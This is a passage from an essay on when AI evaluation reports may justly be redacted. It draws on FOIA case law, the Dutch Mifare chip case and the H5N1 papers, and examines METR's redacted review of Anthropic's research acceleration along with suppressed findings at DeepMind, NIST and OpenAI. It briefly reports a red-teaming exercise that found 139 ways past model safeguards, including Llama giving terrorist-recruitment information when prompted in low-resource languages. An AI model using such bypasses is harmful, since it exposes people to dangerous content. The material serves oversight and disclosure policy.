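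But embarrassment does not support such a claim either. In another case, over a General Electric report held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a court found that Congress had not written the secrecy provision in atomic energy law to protect "merely embarrassing" information, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*.

### From competitive harm to anything kept private

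The Supreme Court discarded the competitive harm test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much individual grocery shops received through the federal food assistance programme. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3, with three justices dissenting in part (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The decision under appeal had rested on longstanding precedent (SCOTUSblog, *Opinion analysis*).

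After this ruling, a company's records could qualify for the exemption without proof that a competitor could use them. The company could instead point out that it had always kept them private, which is usually true of embarrassing records.

The "foreseeable harm" rule, which Congress added in 2016, may limit the effect. It lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. How much the rule limits withholding depends largely on which interest Exemption 4 protects. If it protects the company's commercial interests, the agency must still explain how release would injure the business, so the way the injury would occur matters again. If it protects privacy as such, releasing any private record does the harm, and the rule adds little.

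Redaction clauses in AI evaluation agreements present the same choice. A clause that lets a developer remove "any non-public information", as METR described Anthropic's right in its November redaction notes, works like the 2019 test. Everything an evaluator discovers inside a developer is non-public until someone publishes it, so the developer can remove any finding. A clause limited to information that competitors could use would work like the 1983 test. It would not let the developer remove results just because they are embarrassing, provided that someone else checks the developer's claims of competitive use.

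### The chip that Dutch researchers broke

In a Dutch court case, the chipmaker NXP, formerly part of Philips, cited both security and its own losses. NXP made the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip used in public transport cards and in passes for buildings, including some government offices. About a billion were in circulation by 2008, according to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008). NXP had kept the chip's encryption method secret.

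On March 7, 2008, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen cloned a card and opened a secured door with it. *The Fall of a Tiny Star* (Garcia and Jacobs, 2016), an account by two members of the group, describes what followed. The university told the government the same day, and two experts from the national intelligence service came to see the results on Saturday. NXP learned of them on Sunday. The government tightened entry procedures at sensitive buildings and informed Parliament the following Wednesday, and the researchers then warned the public. They planned to publish the technical details in October.

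NXP wanted publication delayed until 2010. The researchers had sent it the paper in confidence in June. NXP warned in a letter that publication would infringe its intellectual property, endanger the buildings and systems that relied on the chip, and cause NXP substantial damage. It then asked a court in Arnhem for an injunction against the university and Bart Jacobs, the professor who led the group. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) quotes an NXP director, Fred Rausch, as saying the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning of the chip and needed time for extra security measures.

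The judge refused the injunction on July 18. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that NXP had to demonstrate convincingly that a restriction met a pressing social need, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish research. The judge also reasoned that the public had a strong interest in learning about the flaws, because people could then take measures against them. According to Computable, the judge did not think NXP had convincingly shown a short-term security risk. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said the judge thought the university had acted with due care.

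The judge attributed NXP's losses to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", in the translation given by Schneier (2008) in *Hacking Mifare Transport Cards*. The paper gave customers accurate information about what they had bought. According to SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008), the court found that freedom of speech outweighed the company's commercial interests. The judge's remark about the chip goes further, since it suggests that these losses should hardly count.

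The judge's remark is a poor rule if a reviewer applies it to every kind of harm. A burglar who used the paper to clone a pass would also be exploiting a shortcoming of the chip, but the building's owner would still suffer the loss. It is more useful to ask how the harm would happen. NXP would lose sales because customers believed the paper, while a building owner would lose property because a burglar used it. The judge considered the danger of such misuse separately and found the evidence for it too weak.

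Later events supported the judge more than NXP, though they do not show that the paper was harmless. Once the full cipher was public, other researchers improved the attacks and broke a German payment system that used the chip. But Garcia and Jacobs report that by early 2014 the Dutch transport system was blocking only a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and that there was far less fraud than with the old paper tickets. Their account is not neutral, because Jacobs was one of the defendants. They suspect that NXP sued mainly to be able to tell its customers it had tried to stop publication.

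### The argument that reputation is never a ground for withholding

The Arnhem judgment points towards a general argument, which has four premises:

1. Reputational damage reaches a developer only because people come to believe something true about it.
2. A developer has no right to a better reputation than the facts support, at least on matters where it asks others to trust it.
3. The people who would form the belief have a use for it, because they buy the model, regulate it or live with its risks.
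4. A cut needs a justification that readers could accept, such as protecting an attacker's victims or preventing competitors from taking a company's work.

If all four are true, damage to reputation gives a release reviewer no reason to cut anything.

The premise about true belief follows from the definition, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular passage belongs in the category. Someone still has to rule out uplift and competitive use. The claim about deserved reputation is strong for companies but weaker for individuals. An engineer who misconfigured a monitor, or an employee who spoke frankly in an interview, may have a fair claim to stay anonymous. That supports removing a name but leaving in the fact that the monitor was off.

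Readers don't need everything an evaluator learns. A team that spends months in a developer's offices may hear about a feud between two managers that has no bearing on risk. The evaluator should leave it out because it is irrelevant, and should also leave out irrelevant details that flatter the company. A developer may object to this standard because its contract may allow much wider cuts. The contract may entitle the developer to remove a passage, but it gives readers who never signed it no reason to accept the removal.

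**Readers may misunderstand the result.** Suppose an evaluator spends a week drawing out one model's hacking ability and an afternoon on another's, then prints the two scores side by side. Readers will think the second model is weaker than it is. This harm comes from a false belief, so the argument above doesn't dismiss it, but the evaluator can address it by printing the effort beside each score or by reporting the scores separately, without comparing them. OpenAI's economists added context to a sensitive figure of their own. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* describes a study in which they put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term. The company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, introduced it with a warning that exposure to AI was "too blunt a measure" to predict disruption alone. A few people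 will still misquote the number despite such context, which may justify careful wording but would justify suppression only if no accurate wording existed.

**Preliminary results may be wrong.** A developer often knows its systems better than the evaluator and can spot a misread log or a test that ran on the wrong version. It should see the draft, have a chance to correct facts, and be able to publish a reply. If an error comes to light later, the evaluator should correct the report. There is also a case for a short delay while someone checks a disputed result, and the delay should be the same length for good news. Radboud gave NXP the paper more than three months before publication but did not let it veto publication. A longer embargo can leave mistakes uncorrected, as it did with the botulinum toxin that proved less dangerous than first thought once other laboratories could examine it.

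Bad publicity may lead developers to stop voluntarily giving evaluators access. This objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even to a report that is accurate and fully explained. A right of reply won't reassure a developer that simply prefers not to look bad. If that developer stops admitting evaluators, the public may learn less in the long run than it would have from a softened report.

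American courts took this worry seriously for decades. Under the test that Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* describes, commercial information was also confidential if its release would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information later. The Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* says one purpose of the exemption is to assure the government that the information it receives will be reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) says the broader protection after the Supreme Court's ruling might make some companies more willing to supply information.

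The argument is much weaker when the company has no choice about submitting information. The manufacturers in the lens case did not raise it. The D.C. Circuit noted that courts had traditionally thought a legal duty to submit information removed the problem, although the court itself had more recently treated such a duty as important but not always decisive. Developers have mostly admitted AI evaluators voluntarily, so the argument applies fully to them.

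Letting evaluators cut findings to keep their access would nevertheless defeat the purpose of that access. The worse a finding is, the more reason the developer has to end the arrangement, so evaluators would have the strongest case for hiding the results that matter most. Suppose that three evaluations in ten uncover a serious failure. If evaluators publish everything, a clean report means that they found no such failure. If they remove every failure, all ten reports look clean, and a reader who sees one should still think there is a three in ten chance that the evaluator found something serious.

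Private findings have some value, since a developer can fix a problem that the public never hears about. An evaluator may reasonably agree to keep its findings private, as a consultant might, but it should then avoid publishing a report that readers will take for an independent verdict. If an evaluator removes a finding to protect future access, its redaction statement should give that as the reason and not mention security.

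### Three disputes over unfavourable findings

In three disputes that became public in 2025, organisations reportedly withheld findings because the findings would look bad. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous or former staff, and outsiders cannot check it against the unpublished work.

On April 1, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on research papers. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that certain papers face a six-month embargo and that several approvals are required, which are ordinary ways to protect a commercial lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also bars papers that would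 reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Other reported decisions are harder to explain that way. In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also describe DeepMind holding back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, one such paper compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4. A competitor gains little from learning that it is ahead, so if the account is right, the main risk was to Gemini's reputation. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which cannot have been to protect Google's own image in the same way. Berkowitz reports that DeepMind cited responsible disclosure, the practice of giving a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. That is a good reason to delay a paper about a security flaw, but not to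 block an unfavourable comparison.

Secrecy may have harmed DeepMind too. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports figures from Zeki, which tracks the movement of technical staff. DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's attractions. The change in rules and the fall in this ratio happened at about the same time, which is weak evidence that one caused the other. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

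One dispute concerned a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body. The report was completed but never published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 report in *WIRED*, states that they found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when the testers wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of the risk categories in NIST's framework also proved too vague to use.

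People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had withheld the study to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues' own account of the exercise (2025), refers only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and does not give the number of successful attacks.

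A full list of 139 attacks could well have contained security-sensitive detail, but officials could have removed the working methods and published the number and types of failure. Security is not among the reported explanations. If the sources are right, the reputation at risk was mainly the agency's standing with its new political leadership, so a reviewer who works for neither the developer nor the evaluator can still have a reputation to protect. NIST did publish the results of a related pilot a year later (NIST, 2025), though its scenarios were less sensitive. Kennedy and colleagues describe participants trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a television guide reveal spoilers.

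*WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees had left over the matter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Chatterji, who managed the economic research, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the research team's scope (CleanTechnica, 2025).

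Four months later OpenAI published the study that put 18% of jobs at higher risk, so it was not suppressing every uncomfortable number. OpenAI says it also brings in outside economists part-time "to lead their own work". But the complaints continued. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, discusses a *New York Times* report from the spring of 2026 in which anonymous sources accused Lehane of stopping or sidelining long-run economic forecasts and studies of AI's environmental impact, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and the gender gap and urban-rural divide in its use. Lehane, speaking on the record, described a preference for "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Choosing practical research over speculation is legitimate and may justify dropping long-run forecasts of a technology this new, but it is a less convincing reason to drop a count of who uses ChatGPT.

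The sources said the company had a blunter policy of releasing nothing about a problem until it had a solution. Security researchers follow a similar rule when they give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before disclosing it, because criminals could otherwise exploit it. A forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone break into a system, and workers who might lose their jobs could use the warning before anyone has a solution.

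## Commercial secrets and the claim that disclosure would speed up rivals

Much of what an evaluator learns inside an AI developer would neither help a criminal nor embarrass the company. For example, knowing how many chips a developer used to train its latest model could help a competitor decide how much to spend on its own next model. But a criminal without a data centre can do nothing with the figure, and few customers will think less of the company for it.

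Commercial secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and could use it, need their own category. A reviewer who can only label findings security-sensitive or harmless will misclassify them. Calling them security-sensitive stretches the term to cover anything the developer would rather keep private. If the reviewer calls them harmless instead, the developer has to give away work it paid for, which is a good reason to stop admitting evaluators.

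Like a working jailbreak, a commercial secret can do damage if it reaches a single reader, in this case one who works for a rival. The loss falls on the developer, however, rather than on an attacker's victims. A reviewer should check that competitors both lack the information and could use it, as the definition requires. Competitors already have a technique that every large laboratory worked out last year, and they can't build anything with the fact that a developer missed its own safety target.

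In AI, four subjects supply most of the commercial secrets:

- Training methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic has sometimes called improvements of this kind "compute multipliers", because they get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A method with a multiplier of 1.5 is worth as much to a rival as half as many chips again.
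- Compute, meaning both the total and how the developer divides it between pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), reinforcement learning and experiments.
- Data filtering, or the rules for choosing and cleaning the training text. These can overlap with security. If a filter removes dangerous biology, a list of the documents it removed would show an attacker what to read.
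- The state of internal research, which includes the scores of unreleased models, forecasts for the next one, ideas that failed and the problems that are holding researchers up.

An evaluator can mostly avoid these subjects when testing whether a model helps with a virus, but not when assessing how quickly a company's research is speeding up, because nearly all the evidence for that comes from them.

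### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study that, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

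*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

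Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The estimate is less informative about open-ended research, where there is no simple way to grade an answer.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives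 fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

A reader who saw only the published scores could reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up by 10% or nearly tripled its pace. METR settled on a speedup of about two times, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

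METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about twelve times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

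Anthropic cut most of the key evidence, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers", but let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

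The table shows readers which parts of the argument they are taking on trust. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing too. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but they don't know where METR looked. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the lack of an obvious bottleneck significant.

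Readers cannot judge from a table whether the missing evidence would have persuaded them. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same files might have reached a different number. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

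Cotra's attempt to fill one of the gaps shows how much outsiders have to assume. Cotra estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. In Cotra's model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. If compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must supply all of the extra growth, so they have to grow more than twice as fast. Cotra put the increase at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, which is right if multipliers used to supply between half and two thirds of all growth. Cotra then widened the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

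Researchers need compute as well as labour to find multipliers, because they have to run experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so doubling the rate of discovery without extra compute would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra's final guess was about ten times. That is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but it depends on guesses about how much labour matters and about the old share of growth. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might have replaced at least one of those guesses.

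The cuts are not evidence that Anthropic was hiding bad news. Mowshowitz infers that METR's full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but it isn't clear whether disclosing the stronger case would have helped or hurt Anthropic's reputation. The company was preparing for what Chan and Huamani called potentially the biggest initial public offering ever, and evidence of faster research might attract investors and alarm regulators at the same time.

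### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because METR measured the speed-up against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow stretch for Anthropic, as METR thought possible, twice that pace would be less than twice the company's best earlier pace.

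In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator was at 1.97 times the old pace. In Brinsa's account, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's companion review opens with the finding that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is much closer to the private wording than to the public one.

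Working at 1.97 times the old pace is practically the same as working at twice the pace. Over a year, the difference amounts to eleven days of progress at the company's old pace. Nothing METR published is precise enough to detect a difference that small.

Readers of the public version still came away with a definite answer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the growth in capabilities as falling short of the company's definition of a doubling.

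Someone who reads "not yet" will probably assume that the true factor is much less likely to be above 2 than the estimate implies. Suppose the error in an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure, and a modest one given METR's ranges). The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then about 45%. If the centre is moved down to 1.9, to reflect Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high, the chance is still about 34%.

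Anthropic can defend writing "not yet by a factor of 2", because its best estimate was 1.97 and it suspected the true figure was lower. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about which side of two the true figure fell on. Commercial secrecy doesn't justify either omission. The indicator behind the estimate might be a secret, but reading "roughly two" instead wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic did let METR publish the comparison.

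The company's other statements raise the same difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, in September it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Cotra reports that in early November it wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A true factor of 1.97 would fit both statements and the one from August, even though the September statement sounds comfortable and the November one sounds urgent.

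A release reviewer who checked only for deleted passages would have found nothing wrong with the August sentence. The reviewer has to ask whether people who read only the summary and people who read only the full version would give different answers to the main question, which here was whether the models had crossed the threshold. A reviewer can do this only if the developer shares both versions.

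In May, METR (2026) described a related problem in its review of the same section of an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report. That section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and counted one missing response as negative when summarising the results. METR also objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

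METR had no redactions to object to in that case. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the February report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. A developer that leaves evidence out of a report from the start can truthfully say that it redacted nothing.

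A developer can also prevent a finding by cancelling the check that would produce it. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work in the autumn, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The exact division may well be a commercial secret, but a small safety share could also embarrass a company that presents itself as careful. METR could have protected the secret by publishing only whether the safety share was above or below some agreed level, but it had no result to publish. It did disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check.

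### When a faster rival is a danger to the public

Anthropic's stated reason for its November cuts does not make the evidence security-sensitive, because rival laboratories do not intend harm. It does meet the test of competitive harm that the D.C. Circuit adopted in 1983, since the damage would come from competitors using the information. But the claim that disclosure would accelerate other developers can also be an argument about safety, in which the people who suffer are the public and not Anthropic's shareholders. For that, a developer needs all of the following to be true:

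1. Rivals do not know the information and would not soon find it out.
2. They could use it to build more capable models sooner.
3. Their doing so would make a serious accident or misuse more likely.
4. The added risk is worse than what the public loses when it cannot check the evidence.

Information that rivals lack and could use is a commercial secret even if faster competition turns out to be harmless or good for everyone. The safety argument for withholding it also depends on claims about the risks of faster competition, which are much harder to establish.

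Anthropic has a serious case for withholding details that could speed up its rivals. Developers in a close race have less time to test their models and repair their safeguards, and some of those who would study the details may be less careful than Anthropic. Nobody can take back a training method after publication. A company that believes development should slow down has good reason to withhold such details, and Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace while METR was still at work. White told the House of Commons committee that Amodei has since proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

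The cuts also left METR's main conclusions public, and specialists used them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), calculated that METR's figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress. All of the forecasters now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Previously, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of this before 2029. If readers this well informed could use the conclusions without the evidence, the cuts may have done less harm than they seem to have. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

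The argument's main weakness is that it has no natural limit, because anything that explains why AI research is speeding up might help someone speed it up further. A developer could therefore use it to remove evidence of the risk the evaluator came to study. The forecasters' reaction also shows how much now depends on METR's word. If METR misjudged the withheld evidence, the forecasters have repeated its mistake and have no way to find it.

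The argument also assumes that the public is safer when Anthropic keeps its lead. A lead improves safety only if the company uses some of it to proceed more carefully, and METR found Anthropic improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If a leading developer keeps its secrets but still rushes, the secrecy protects its market share without giving anyone more time.

Publication might even slow the race between developers. If the withheld evidence convinced several governments that the whole industry was moving too fast, they might impose limits on every developer. Rivals would then have less freedom to use what they learned from the report. This outcome is speculative, but so is the danger from faster rivals, and a reviewer who considers either should weigh both.

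The argument is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A compute multiplier of 1.5 would plainly speed up a laboratory that lacked it, and details of a bottleneck could save a rival months of work on the wrong problem. An estimate of algorithmic progress shows competitors how well Anthropic is doing, but not its methods. A forecast of a future model's scores would mainly help a rival time its own release, which might cost Anthropic sales without speeding up anyone's research. Outsiders can't sort Anthropic's actual cuts this way, but a reviewer who has seen them could require the company to state, for each one, what a rival would do differently and roughly how much time that would save.

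### The committee's request for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for roughly this kind of explanation. In a letter on November 27, he asked the company to provide the complete report within a week or explain why it had made each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

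Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4. White wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers, and gave this as a single explanation for all the redactions. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the loss of outside verification a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had acknowledged the same loss and given the same two reasons on X in November.

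Byrne, the chair, replied to White the same day and accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material. But Byrne argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

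Confidential disclosure removes most of the harm whether Anthropic is worried about speeding up a dangerous race or about losing its commercial lead, because rivals would not see the evidence. A developer that fears a dangerous race should want governments to have the best evidence about it, since they are among the few bodies that could slow it down, but one that only wants to protect its lead gains nothing in return for the risk of a leak.

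Other decisions can provide similar clues:

| The developer's choice | If it fears a dangerous race | If it is protecting its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show the evidence to a government in confidence | Has a reason to agree | Has only the risk of a leak to consider |
| Whether to share a method that makes models safer but no more capable | Shares it with rivals | Keeps it if customers will pay for it |
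| What to do with a longer lead | Spends part of it on testing and safeguards | Spends it on faster releases |
| Whether to reveal a research advance that would impress investors | Still withholds the details | Reveals as much as helps the share price |

None of these clues is decisive, and a company can easily have both motives. At least one of Anthropic's decisions, to pause the release of its next frontier model, fits the fear of a race. The MP David Reed asked ministers about the pause in a question that appears in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

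A company that cares only about its profits may still be right that publishing a passage would help a reckless competitor. The reviewer should judge that claim directly where possible, and use the company's conduct to decide how far to trust it on points that nobody else can check.

Anthropic might have honest reasons to refuse even a confidential request. A report shared with a committee of politicians and their staff may leak, and agreeing to one legislature's request would make it hard to refuse others. Mowshowitz has already suggested that the US Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. But these are objections to sharing the report with a legislature, and Anthropic could answer them by proposing a safer reader.

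The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is an obvious candidate. In a parliamentary answer to Reed on December 3, the Foreign Office said the institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before release. White's letter also mentions the company's work with the institute. The institute does not sell a competing model, and its staff could probably distinguish a compute multiplier from an awkward forecast. METR has the same expertise and has already read the evidence, but it acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

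A confidential reader would help the public only if it could report its conclusions publicly. It could state, without revealing the evidence, whether the withheld material supports METR's estimate and whether a competitor could use each part of what Anthropic removed. Governments also have reputations to protect, as the unpublished NIST study suggests, so the terms should give the reader a right to publish its answer even if it is awkward for ministers. If Anthropic refused a secure and technically able reader on these terms, fear of embarrassment or regulation would be a more likely reason than fear of a leak to rivals or a wish to slow a race.

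## Publishing a conclusion without the method behind it

When a developer objects to a passage, the obvious compromise is to publish the conclusion without the method. An evaluator can report that a safeguard failed in 12 of 200 trials without printing the prompt that defeated it. This works only if the conclusion is harmless on its own and readers still have a reason to believe it without the method. A few overall results are harmful even without the method. A reviewer looking for danger can also easily forget to ask what evidence readers will have left.

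Scientists, journals and courts have tried similar compromises for research on a flu virus, a car key and a toxin, but only the car key compromise worked well.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the work at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led it at the University of Wisconsin. Wild H5N1 did not spread reliably between people, but it was often fatal. In the World Health Organization figures that Lewis and colleagues quote, 454 of 860 people with confirmed infections had died.

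The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended withholding key details, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The public would learn that H5N1 could potentially spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, but not how to make it do so.

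The board changed its mind within four months. In February 2012 the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a WHO meeting, then revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes a second review on March 29 and 30. The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

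The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. New evidence also suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help officials monitor wild strains. And if the United States appeared to be hiding information useful to public health, other countries might stop cooperating on flu.

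The six dissenters thought that the altered viruses spread through the air and seemed about as dangerous as the original strain, and that Fouchier's paper would therefore help an attacker immediately. They doubted that officials could use knowledge of the mutations soon, and worried that a list made in a laboratory would distract them from the mutations that mattered in nature.

The mutations were a small part of these papers, but they were the useful part as well as the sensitive one. An attacker could use them to build the virus, and a health official could use them to recognise it in a dead bird. A redacted paper could have stated its conclusion and still been of little use to the official. AI evaluations don't always have this problem. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model can use a safeguard's failure rate without seeing the prompts that made it fail.

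It was also very hard to tell how sensitive the details were. Even with the full papers, access to the authors and a classified briefing, a third of the board's voting members disagreed with the rest about what the viruses could do. Someone with only a redacted version could hardly have settled the question.

Both sides of the board agreed on the need for a secure way to share such details with people who had a legitimate use for them, but none existed. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could only classify research or leave it open. Classification was impractical because the laboratories had done the work in the open, and redaction would have required export controls.

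The board still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. It proposed withholding less than it had in December, and it specified the harm it wanted to prevent.

### One sentence about a car key

Megamos Crypto is a chip inside a car key that stops thieves from starting the engine without the key. The car sends the chip a random number. Both combine it with a secret key using the same secret formula, called a cipher, and the car starts only if the chip returns the right answer.

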